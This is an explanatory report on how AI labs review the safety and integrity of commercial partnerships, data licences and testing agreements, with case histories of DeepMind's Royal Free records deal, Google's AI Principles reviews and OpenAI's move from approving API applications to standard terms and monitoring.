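# How AI labs review the safety and integrity of commercial partnerships, data collaborations and model-sharing agreements

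## What a partnership review covers and who does it

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large AI models. They sign many contracts to sell access, buy data, work with universities and let outsiders test systems before release. Before signing, a lab's lawyers and safety staff look at who the other side (the counterparty) is, what it plans to do, and which terms would limit the damage if the deal went wrong. This report calls that work "partnership review", and several departments usually share it.

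Reviewers assess safety risk and integrity risk. Safety risk is the chance that a deal leads to harm through misuse, model failure, or the loss of the model or its data. This includes the risk that a customer uses the model to write malware. Integrity risk is the chance that a deal involves hidden funding, conflicts of interest, corruption, unlawfully obtained data or compromised test results. For example, a benchmark with an undisclosed funder is an integrity problem even if nobody gets hurt.

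Labs keep their review files private. Outsiders can read published terms, job advertisements, court records and the companies' own statements, but all of these have limits as evidence. A job advertisement describes what a company wants someone to do, but doesn't show how often that person prevails in disagreements with the sales team. Standard terms are a starting point, and a large customer may negotiate different ones in an unpublished contract.

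### The kinds of deal

Much of the review depends on whether the partner receives a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the lab. With API access, the customer uses the model over the internet while the weights stay on servers run by the lab or its cloud partner.

| Deal | The lab hands over | The lab receives |
|---|---|---|
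| Direct customer | Model outputs | Money, and inputs that may contain personal data or trade secrets |
| Reseller or cloud partner | The right to sell access, sometimes with weights on the partner's servers | Revenue and a route to more customers |
| Data licence | Money | Existing text, images or records |
| Commissioned data | Money, and instructions that reveal what the lab is training for | New data made to order |
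| Research collaboration | Model access, staff time, sometimes a grant | Expertise, data, publishable findings |
| Testing agreement | Early or less restricted access, confidential technical details | Findings about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |

In a direct sale, the main worry is that the customer will misuse the model's outputs, for example for fraud, cyberattacks or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to train competing models through the service, and OpenAI's standard services agreement has a similar ban with some exceptions. The customer also takes a risk, because its confidential data passes through the lab's systems. Anthropic promises not to train on that data, and OpenAI promises the same unless the customer explicitly agrees.

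When a lab offers its model through a reseller or cloud partner, it may not know who is using the model or from which country. If the weights sit on the partner's machines, the lab also depends on the partner's security. Anthropic's terms forbid resale without its approval. In spring 2026, the company advertised for a lawyer to draft distribution terms for approved routes, such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex, and to handle partners' compliance problems (*Product Counsel, Claude Platform*).

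In a data licence, the risk to the lab comes from the data it receives. If the seller had no right to the data, or the people in it never consented, the lab may face a claim long after training, when it can no longer just return the data. Reviewers therefore ask for provenance, a record of where the data came from and what rights and consents cover it.

Commissioned data raises the same questions and also creates a risk of leaks. The instructions a lab gives a supplier show which skills the lab is trying to improve, and a supplier that works for two labs can carry one lab's methods to the other. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, guard against this in professional services by barring people whom a subcontractor assigns to OpenAI work from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written approval. Whether OpenAI's data suppliers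 accept the same rule is not public.

Research collaborations are harder to assess because much of what the partners exchange is knowledge. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* pages describe biology partnerships in which the company contributes expertise in AI models and interpretability (the study of what happens inside those models), and research institutions contribute the scientific problems. The results might help someone make a weapon. They might also embarrass the lab, in which case it matters whether the contract lets the lab delay or change the publication.

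A testing agreement lets outsiders examine a model closely, sometimes before its safeguards are finished. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a collaboration agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, the two governments' testing bodies. Over the year Microsoft also worked with ten firms that test AI systems generally, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A tester can leak what it learns. It can also assess a lab too leniently because it needs the lab's money or goodwill, which is harder to detect.

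### Who does the reviewing

Commercial counsel, the lawyers who draft and negotiate contracts, handle the widest range of deals. Anthropic's *Commercial Counsel* advertisement covers sales contracts, research and product partnerships, procurement and computing infrastructure. By August 2026 Anthropic had a separate post for safety and research contracts, described in *Commercial Counsel, SPARC (Safety, Policy, and Research Contracts)* (2026). These contracts include arrangements to share information about threats with security organisations. The same lawyer also supports the sales teams, and must escalate legal risks "while supporting business momentum." This is normal for a company lawyer, but it means the person who spots a problem is also under pressure to close the deal. OpenAI's *Counsel, Commercial* advertisement lists finding "commercial, product, regulatory, privacy, and other legal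 issues" in transactions among the duties, without naming misuse.

Research counsel handle deals other than sales. Anthropic's 2026 *Research Counsel* posting covers data sourcing and licensing, external collaborations, publication review and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. It also covers tiered access for biosecurity researchers, which lets vetted scientists use a model in ways the public can't. Anthropic's *Frontier Counsel* posting overlaps with this one and adds cross-border data transfers and contracts with vendors who help probe models for weaknesses. hotfix.jobs' *Associate General Counsel, Advanced AI & Privacy* listing, for a lab the text does not name, describes the work on vendors, collaborations and data in almost the same words. The role may be becoming standard, or labs may be borrowing from each other's advertisements.

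Anthropic's trust and safety team, called Safeguards, maintains the usage policy, which lists the forbidden and restricted uses that customers accept with the contract. The team's *External Policy & Partnerships Manager, Safeguards* joins negotiations when a customer raises safeguards terms, and consults the policy's owners so that customers get consistent answers. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026), an enforcement analyst decides when to request proof of identity, what proof to request, and what evidence a blocked customer needs to regain access. The analyst also decides hard cases about resellers and restricted regions.

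Security staff look at the partner's systems. Anthropic says in its voluntary commitments that it inspects and controls its third-party supply chain, but gives little detail on how. When something goes wrong, the lawyer in Anthropic's *Product Counsel, Safety* post works with security staff and determines whom the company must notify by law or under its contracts. Privacy lawyers deal with personal data on both sides of a deal. Policy staff bring contacts and subject knowledge, especially with governments. Anthropic advertised for a *Commercial Counsel, Public Sector* to help the policy team negotiate agreements for governments to test its models by attacking them. A policy role at Anthropic supports partnerships on synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers check orders for dangerous sequences.

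Few companies name a body above these specialists that looks at partnerships, but Google DeepMind does. According to its *Responsibility & Safety* page, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chairs, evaluates "research, projects and collaborations" against Google's AI Principles.

It is less clear who reviews integrity risk. The duties listed in Anthropic's job advertisements for research, SPARC and platform counsel include nothing about a partner's funders or conflicts of interest. Corporate compliance teams commonly check these things, and Anthropic's may well do so, but the advertisements don't show whether it does.

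### The order of work

Corporate deals ordinarily go through intake, risk sorting, due diligence, negotiation, approval or escalation, monitoring and exit. AI labs have documented parts of this process. A given lab deal may go through all seven steps in this order, but that is an inference from how large companies work.

Microsoft gives the fullest account of intake and risk sorting, though it wrote the process mainly for product releases. Employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software sends the case to the requirements that fit its risk level. Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases came in from July 2025 to June 2026. A case goes to a separate Sensitive Uses review if foreseeable use or misuse could do one of the following:

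- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets health care first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as cameras with image recognition in public spaces might.

More than 450 cases reached that review in the same year. Nearly 30% of them, or roughly 130, were custom solutions for particular customers, and about a fifth of those concerned health care and life sciences. The figures count submissions and don't show how many Microsoft turned down or changed. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also refers to "restricted" and "unsupported" uses, so some requests are subject to a standing rule before anyone reviews them individually.

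Due diligence means checking a counterparty and its plans before signing, and again during the contract. OpenAI has unusually specific requirements for subcontractors. They must verify each worker's identity to a high US government standard, search criminal records for the previous seven years where the law allows, and compare names with sanctions and export-control lists. They must also give OpenAI a list of the people involved at least 15 days before work starts. There is less public information about checks on customers. Anthropic's terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their identity and use of the service, which by extension lets Anthropic ask who owns them, but the terms do not specify when it asks. Outsiders mostly have to infer how labs check a data seller's claims about its rights.

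Negotiation usually starts from a template. Anthropic's SPARC lawyers maintain templates and playbooks, which are internal guides to which changes a lawyer may accept and which need someone senior. Their contents are private. Who can refuse a valuable deal, the most important question at the approval step, is also private. The council at Google DeepMind advises research and product teams, which is weaker than having a veto. In Google's older *AI Principles review process*, senior executives decided cases that might affect several products. Monitoring and exit are easier to follow because the contracts spell out much of what the parties may do.

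### What the clauses can and cannot do

A contract clause is a promise that works if the other party is honest or fears the consequences of breaking it. A barrier is a technical control that makes a forbidden act difficult whatever the other party intends, such as a classifier that blocks requests for malware. Monitoring and audits are ways to find out that someone has broken a promise or got past a barrier. If a usage policy bans cyberattacks but there is no barrier or monitoring to support it, the ban stops only people who are willing to follow it.

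The permitted-use clause sets out what the counterparty may do, and both Anthropic and OpenAI make their usage policies part of the contract. A flow-down clause extends the counterparty's obligations to people the lab has no contract with. OpenAI's customers must not permit their own users to break its restrictions, and its subcontractors must bind any approved third party to safeguards at least as protective as their own. OpenAI owes its customers a similar duty. Under its *Data Processing Addendum*, it imposes contractual obligations on the companies that process customers' data for it. The effect of a flow-down clause depends on what the counterparty does in practice. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* page advises business customers to explain permitted uses and to warn or suspend repeat offenders. It also invites them, but does not require them, to send a scrambled identifier for each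 user so that Anthropic can trace a violation to one person.

Confidentiality clauses limit who may see the other side's information and for what purpose. Security clauses require specific safeguards for that information. For example, OpenAI requires subcontractors to encrypt confidential data and fix critical vulnerabilities within 15 days. Incident-notice clauses set a deadline for reporting security incidents. OpenAI gives its subcontractors 24 hours and bars them from notifying customers or regulators themselves unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it.

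Audit rights depend heavily on who is buying. OpenAI may inspect a subcontractor's documents and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI's customers may once a year request a copy of an independent auditor's report.

Monitoring customers is more contentious because it means keeping their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic had therefore begun to keep data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model, which banks and other regulated customers found difficult to accept. Under the new arrangement, the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's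 automated systems scan the logs and send any warning to the customer's staff, without an Anthropic employee needing to read them.

This should work well against a thief with stolen credentials or a rogue employee. It looks weaker if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the warning goes to that same customer, and Anthropic does not explain in the announcement what happens then. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no data retention, which by Anthropic's own reasoning leaves a gap in detection.

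Suspension is the quickest remedy. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the usage policy, and it is not liable for the resulting losses. OpenAI can first ask the customer to suspend the offending user. Termination ends the contract and is often slower, because both companies' terms give a party 30 days to fix a material breach.

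An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses when an outsider sues. Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property, and customers defend Anthropic against claims that arise from their breaches of the usage policy. Neither duty has a cap. But if a breach hurts only Anthropic, as distillation might, Anthropic's terms limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. OpenAI has a similar cap but removes it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which would probably cover deliberate copying. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a customer that disables or ignores the relevant safety features loses the indemnity for outputs that infringe someone's rights.

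Deletion clauses set out what each party may keep after a contract ends. Anthropic and its customers must destroy each other's confidential information on request, except for backups and anything the law requires them to keep. OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days of termination but may keep abusive material where the law requires it or to protect others from harm. It can demand evidence of disposal from subcontractors. That evidence covers only the copies a subcontractor admits to having. A partner that secretly kept a copy of a model's weights could still run the model after the contract ended.

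## The first reviews of partners and customers, 2015 to 2020

In September 2015 Google signed an eight-page agreement to receive patient records from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of public hospitals. Google's subsidiary DeepMind, an AI company with no experience of providing health care, would use the records to build an app called Streams. It alerts a clinician's phone when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) reconstructs the deal from the agreement, documents released under freedom of information law and the parties' public statements.

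### Patient records at the Royal Free

DeepMind and the hospital told the public that Streams was about kidney injury, but the agreement also let Google build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", and a platform offering analytics to other hospitals. The agreement didn't limit the use of AI on the records or require Google to keep them apart from the other personal data it holds. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the records to Google accounts or products. An audit in 2018 found that DeepMind was using patient information only for Streams, so it may well have kept its promise, but the hospital would have struggled to enforce that promise because it wasn't in the contract.

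The hospital sent identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The records included every blood test from the previous five years, admissions and discharges, and treatment unrelated to kidneys, such as setting broken bones. Nobody told the patients or asked for their consent.

The Royal Free and DeepMind justified sharing the records under a rule about direct care. A British hospital may share a patient's record without the patient's permission when the recipient is helping to care for that patient, as when a surgeon hands over to a nurse. The rule fits patients whose blood tests led doctors to monitor them for kidney injury. But the condition affects roughly one in six inpatients, by the Royal Free's figure, and the shared records included people who had never had the relevant test, had left the hospital or had died. The hospital argued that any patient might develop kidney injury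 one day. Powles and Hodson point out that the same reasoning would let DeepMind hold the records of everyone the health service treats.

The parties made one outside check before the transfer, a self-assessment form about the security of the computer systems. The health service's IT body reviewed the form in December 2015, after the records had moved. Neither party consulted the data protection regulator, the medical devices regulator or the Health Research Authority, which can approve the use of records without consent. Nine days after signing the agreement, the parties began a privacy impact assessment, a study of how a project could affect people's privacy, but the assessment left out the patients who would never have the kidney test.

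The parties set the terms before they assessed the risk, though accounts differ on when the data was transferred. Powles and Hodson give 18 November 2015, about six weeks after the assessment began, while the patients' barristers later dated the first transfer to October. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* that the assessment came only after DeepMind had the data.

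Before any records were transferred, a reviewer should have asked what the app would do for each group of patients that required their records. The hospital could have shared the records of patients under monitoring on the basis of direct care. For everyone else, it would have needed consent, research approval or anonymised records, or it would have had to leave them out. These options were realistic, because DeepMind's later research deals with other London medical institutions used anonymised data and had research approval beforehand.

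The hospital might have been able to defend the size of the transfer if it had made the case in 2015. In 2017 the ICO was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records, but the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) accepted that clinical testing had needed large volumes of data to keep patients safe.

### The finding against the hospital

In April 2016 an investigation by *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer. On 3 July 2017 the regulator found that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free*, a law firm's summary of the findings, lists both the scale of the transfer and deficiencies in the written agreement as problems. It also notes that patients who didn't know about the testing could not object to it.

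In its *Royal Free* (2017) announcement, the ICO asked the hospital to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to put things right. The hospital had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit that the regulator could publish. The ICO had the power to issue fines of up to £500,000 but did not fine the hospital. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, A&O Shearman doubts that it could have, because the law allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

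DeepMind avoided the finding because data protection law distinguishes controllers from processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal duties, while a processor acts on the controller's instructions. The agreement called DeepMind a processor. Powles and Hodson thought this doubtful, since DeepMind was using expertise the hospital lacked to choose how to structure and test the data. Suleyman and King (2017), writing for DeepMind in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, reported that the regulator's undertaking treated DeepMind as a processor, but still apologised for underestimating the rules on patient data and the public's fears about a large technology company. By then DeepMind and the hospital had replaced the 2015 agreement with a far more detailed one, and DeepMind had begun publishing its health service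 contracts.

Patients had no more success against the companies in court. A claim on behalf of about 1.6 million people failed on appeal in December 2024, according to the barristers who brought it (Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). The judges thought such group claims would always be very difficult, because a patient's reasonable expectation of privacy depends on individual circumstances. The ruling leaves open whether one patient with a strong case could have won.

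Royal Free London hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit the regulator had asked for, and Linklaters concluded that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful. The hospital also stressed the finding that the app used no AI, only a simple decision tree used across the whole health service. The National Data Guardian (2018), Dame Fiona Caldicott, whose office speaks for patients on the use of health data, objected to the auditors' test for a breach of confidence, which was based on the clinician's conscience. She thought the patient's view should decide the matter. In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, she also rejected direct care as the basis for the original data sharing.

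The regulator agreed with her about confidentiality, though that area of law was outside its remit. In July 2019 it closed the case with no outstanding data protection concerns. A sound audit of how a hospital used an app in 2018 does not necessarily justify the data it sent in 2015.

DeepMind's Streams team then moved to Google Health, and in September 2019 the Royal Free replaced its DeepMind agreements with new ones. MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reports that Google later shut the app down while the hospital was still using it. As far as Powles and Hodson's account shows, the two-year agreement from 2015 did not cover a reorganisation of the partner or the end of the product. A hospital that builds its care around a partner's product needs terms for both.

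### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The main risk in Project Maven lay in what Google supplied, AI to help the US military analyse drone footage, rather than in what it received, as at the Royal Free. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) describes months of internal argument, a petition in April 2018 and dozens of resignations the following month. The Quint reports that about 4,000 employees signed the petition, asking for a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

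Google decided not to renew the contract, which expired in 2019. It published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, days after confirming that decision, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

The principles were probably only partly a concession to the protest, though their timing makes them look like one. Drafting had begun in mid-2017, according to *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020), an account by a Google Cloud director. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the petition changed the text.

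In the 2018 principles Google set seven objectives, such as social benefit and safety testing, and named four kinds of work it would not do:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
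- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

It kept the right to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

These rules don't clearly settle the case that caused the protest. Software that labels objects in drone footage doesn't itself injure anyone, but an officer might use the labels to choose a target. Whether that "directly" facilitates injury depends on how the customer uses the software, which a supplier may not be able to see, and the same difficulty arose in disputes over military contracts in 2025 and 2026. People therefore had to apply the principles to particular projects, and by December 2018 Google had set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals.

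### How Google's review worked

According to Google's one-page summary, any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas. They first identified the principles relevant to the case. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, human rights specialists, social scientists and lawyers, then made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company advised on the technology and its uses.

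Reviewers then analysed the scale and scope of the possible benefits and harms. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a later version of the method, in which risk depends on the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers were to start with the inherent risk, before any safeguards. They also had to count the harm of not launching, for example when a delayed medical tool leaves patients without a better diagnosis. Counting this harm is fair, but it gives a product team an argument for approval in almost any case.

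Reviewers consulted specialists on privacy, security and fairness, and compared each case with earlier decisions. They could approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Decisions that might affect several products went to a council of senior executives, whose rulings could become precedents for later reviews. Adjustments included technical tests for bias, advice from outside human rights experts, and changes to the product or its terms.

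Google's review of a paper by its own researchers shows most of these steps. The paper described a text-to-speech system that could adapt to a new voice with much less data than usual. The system could help people who had lost the ability to speak, but a fraudster might use it to imitate someone. Reviewers judged the danger limited because the system needed better recordings than ordinary internet audio, and listeners could still tell the copies from the real speaker. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reports that the company published the paper but did not plan to release the models or the code for building them from arbitrary recordings. Google later used the decision as the starting point for a company-wide approach to synthetic speech, and consulted senior technical and business leaders because several products could use the technology.

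Precedents save time and make decisions more consistent. They also repeat early mistakes in later decisions, and outsiders can't check the precedents when most decisions are private. Frey still rejects the obvious alternative, a checklist that sorts uses into acceptable and unacceptable. She had tried to write one and found that whether a use was acceptable depended on how the technology, the data and the setting combined.

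### Separate reviews for products and deals

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, ran one review for products and another for early customer deals. Product reviewers assessed what a service could do in general and produced a plan for bringing it into line with the principles. Because this work did not need to be repeated for every sale, deal reviewers could concentrate on projects in which Google would build custom AI for a client, beyond what it already sold to everyone.

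The division matches a factor in the 2018 principles, which distinguish between providing a general tool, integrating tools for a customer and developing a custom solution. Google knows more about a custom project and has more responsibility for it.

Google reviewed deals well before signing. It's much easier to turn down a client before the sales team has promised anything. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the deal committee consisted of four senior executives from different parts of the company, and all four had to agree. They could escalate a case to the executive council.

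Credit scoring is the best documented example of the two reviews working together. In 2019 the product committee decided against a creditworthiness product because, with the data and technology of the time, it could have disadvantaged people by race or gender. The committee confirmed this decision in mid-2020. Meanwhile, clients had proposed custom systems for the same purpose, and the deal committee rejected many of them case by case. Without the deal review, clients could have commissioned the kind of product that the product committee had rejected. In 2020 Google Cloud paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks.

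On this description, the deal committee would not have reviewed a customer who bought a standard product and put it to an unforeseen use. Google would have had to rely on the product's built-in limits and the terms of service.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review, described in the previous section, selects cases by their consequences for people, whereas Google Cloud's deal review started from the form of the transaction. A custom stock-control system for a shop would fall within Google's scope but probably wouldn't trigger Microsoft's review. A standard product sold for deciding who gets treated first should trigger Microsoft's review, however ordinary the contract. Microsoft's approach seems better at catching dangerous uses of ordinary products, if employees can foresee the use and answer the intake questions honestly.

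The published counts don't show which company was stricter, and neither company's figures include a refusal rate for customer deals. Microsoft's figures cover only cases submitted to its Sensitive Uses review. Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months, and Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* refers to thousands between 2019 and 2022. Those totals mix research, products and other projects.

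### Whether a company can judge its own revenue

These reviewers worked for the company that stood to earn the money. Senior executives settled the hardest cases, and some of those executives ran the businesses that wanted the deals. Clients and the public had no right to see the reasons for a decision. Frey argues that publishing every decision would breach privacy commitments and is unnecessary, so long as people understand how Google decides. But people who know only the procedure can't tell whether the committee gave in when a contract was large enough.

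Google's defenders can argue that insiders see a deal while it is still easy to change. At the Royal Free, the press and regulators got involved after the records had been transferred. Google's internal reviewers also turned down business. Besides rejecting the credit-scoring work, the company held back a general-purpose facial recognition service in 2018. Because all four members had to agree, a single doubtful executive could stop a deal, or at least force it to a higher level of review.

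This reply shows that the reviews had some effect, but not that they were independent. Google chose which refusals to publicise and did not disclose what they cost. VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) reports that Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019. Google dissolved it the following month. Even if the council had lasted, it could only have advised Google, not blocked a contract. The Maven protest was independent of management, unlike the later committees, but it came after Google had taken the work.

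Google's later documents put more weight on who the customer is. Under its 2022 framework for surveillance projects, reviewers were to examine the end use, then the user, and then the safeguards. The safeguards could include contract terms that require the customer to blur faces, and outside organisations that track how the customer uses the technology. That year Google also moved the central review team into its company-wide compliance office, while Google Cloud kept its two separate assessments. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) presented the company's approach as four phases in the life of a model or product: research, design, govern and share. Google has not made public how many customer deals it has refused since the credit-scoring pause.

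## From approving each customer to standard terms, 2020 to 2025

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a language model that could attempt almost any task a customer described in English. OpenAI was selling the same general tool to everybody, so it had to ask customers how they planned to use it. Google Cloud's deal reviewers already knew what a custom system was for, because Google was going to build it. Within two and a half years OpenAI had stopped asking most customers and relied on standard terms and monitoring instead.

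### Approval before launch

OpenAI started with a private beta, for which people had to request access. Early participants included the discussion site Reddit, the study app Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling API access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for research, and few organisations could afford to run such a large model. OpenAI could also narrow or withdraw access if an application turned out to be harmful, which it couldn't do once other people had copies of the model.

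Developers admitted to the beta could experiment, but an application had to pass a further check, called production review, before it went live. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the company supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer planned to do about misuse.

Open-endedness was a key factor. An application that turns any prompt into unlimited text is much more useful to a spammer than a flashcard app that writes one-sentence definitions. Developers could make a risky idea safer by having a person check the outputs, restricting who could use the application, filtering or shortening the text, or keeping the model to one topic. OpenAI would also cut off applications that did too little to stop their users from misusing them, even if the developers had good intentions.

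Over time OpenAI turned its judgements into published rules. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for particular cases, and by November 2021 its guidelines listed uses that it would almost always approve. Frey had tried to write a similar list at Google Cloud and given up. OpenAI's task may have been easier because it was judging what one model did with text.

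The review depended on what developers told OpenAI, so someone could describe one product and later run another, and only monitoring would reveal the switch. The work was also growing. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported that, nine months after the launch, more than 300 applications were using the model and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform. A small staff can review 300 applications in nine months, but probably not one from each of those developers. OpenAI did not, however, give workload as its reason for changing course.

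### From approval to monitoring

In November 2021 OpenAI removed the waitlist for its API, so any developer in a supported country could sign up and start experimenting. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards made this possible, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a free filter for harmful content. It still reviewed applications built on the API before they went live.

OpenAI also published a list of content that it prohibited anyone from knowingly generating through the service, such as hate speech, political campaign material and malware. It banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable material, and it intended to loosen some bans as the system improved.

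OpenAI dropped the approval step about a year later. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch as soon as they had submitted an application for review, as long as they followed the policies. The registration form that OpenAI apparently used in this period asked for a two-sentence description and a short screen recording, and included an instruction to send an identifier for each end user. On 9 November OpenAI also stopped requiring registration. According to the company's explanation, which a forum user copied out in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI believed that a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively, with less friction for developers.

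There is evidence for the safety half of that explanation, although it deserves some suspicion because less friction also meant more sales. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies.

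OpenAI originally capped the length of outputs because past influence operations involved people writing long misleading articles. When it let a small number of customers generate longer text, it found that the cap had made little difference to policy violations. The company came to think that short posts that spread or boost misleading content might be more dangerous.

These findings are a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for abolishing the review. OpenAI didn't say how many of the abusers had passed production review, how many had lied to get through it, or how many people the review had deterred. It also admitted being slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. OpenAI had been running both systems together, so the choice in 2022 was whether to keep the review as well as the monitoring.

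When OpenAI dropped registration, it lost information about the context in which customers used its models. The production reviewer would have asked whether a customer ranking ten job applicants was a student doing an exercise or an employer deciding whom to hire. A monitoring system has only the text of the request, which looks much the same in both cases.

Soon afterwards, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped using data from API customers to train models unless they opted in, as TechCrunch reported in *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. It also set a 30-day retention period, with stricter options for customers who needed them. Businesses had good reason to want both changes, but OpenAI was now relying on traffic data to find misuse while promising to keep less of it.

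### What the standard terms ask of customers

The usage policy now covers much of what reviewers once checked by hand. OpenAI merged its rules on applications and on content into one policy in February 2023, and in October 2025 it adopted a single set of rules for all its products.

Human review is the main requirement for high-stakes uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields such as housing, employment, credit, insurance and medicine. The version in force since 20 November 2026 refers to "actions" and includes transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI described this as a clarification in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, but the new wording seems to cover more. For example, a program that files someone's benefits claim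 may not decide anything, but a mistake in the form could cause that person to lose the benefit.

Neither version defines human review, so a clerk who approves hundreds of automated refusals an hour might satisfy the wording while adding almost no protection. A use-case reviewer could have asked how long the clerk spends on each file, but a general policy has no step for asking such questions.

Even with human review, customers may not use OpenAI's services for real-time biometric identification in public spaces, for social scoring, or to predict from personal traits alone that someone will commit a crime.

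The 2026 policy also changes the rule on professional advice. Under the 2025 wording, customers could not use the service to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The new rule covers people who build or offer AI tools that advise others. It therefore applies more clearly to a company selling a legal chatbot, and seems not to cover a tenant who asks about their own lease. OpenAI adds in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It does sell a version of ChatGPT for health care, but tells clinicians to verify its answers and not to use it to analyse medical images.

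The two labs' contracts also divide responsibility between lab and customer. The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | The customer alone judges whether they are accurate and suitable | The customer judges whether they are suitable, and where a person should review them |
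| Duties toward end users | Obtain the consents the service needs; keep out minors who lack a parent's consent | Warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them |
| Grounds for suspension | A legal requirement, a breach, or a security emergency | Reasonable belief in a breach, an attack or illegality; a material rise in costs; loss of a necessary supplier |
| Outside claims the customer must cover | Those related to breaches, the customer's content or its applications | Those related to the customer's inputs and data, or to use that breaks the rules |
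| Use of customer content for training | Only with the customer's explicit agreement | Forbidden by default |

Anthropic's contract also incorporates its usage policy, which can set stricter requirements for particular uses. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers can let Anthropic train on their data by switching on Development Partner Mode.

The indemnities differ in a way that could be expensive for customers. Suppose a company builds a tutoring app and a parent sues the lab over a dangerous answer. Under OpenAI's wording, the company must defend OpenAI because the claim concerns its app, even if the company followed every rule. Anthropic's wording appears narrower, but Anthropic could argue that the claim is "related to" the user's input because the model's answer responds to something a user typed.

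The labs promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over injuries. The customer therefore carries much of the financial risk of an unsafe answer. That gives it a reason to test its product, if it has read the contract and has enough money to lose in a lawsuit.

### Suspension without a court

Enforcing these rules through legal action would be slow and often unrewarding for a lab. Anthropic's terms require the parties to try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before either can take it to private arbitration, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar 60-day period. Either party to Anthropic's contract may still ask for an order to stop certain conduct.

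Winning damages from customers is harder, because the lab may have lost little itself. If a customer uses a model to defraud pensioners, for example, the pensioners suffer most of the loss. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to claim indirect losses from customers who broke its use restrictions, though the agreement's usual cap on damages still applied.

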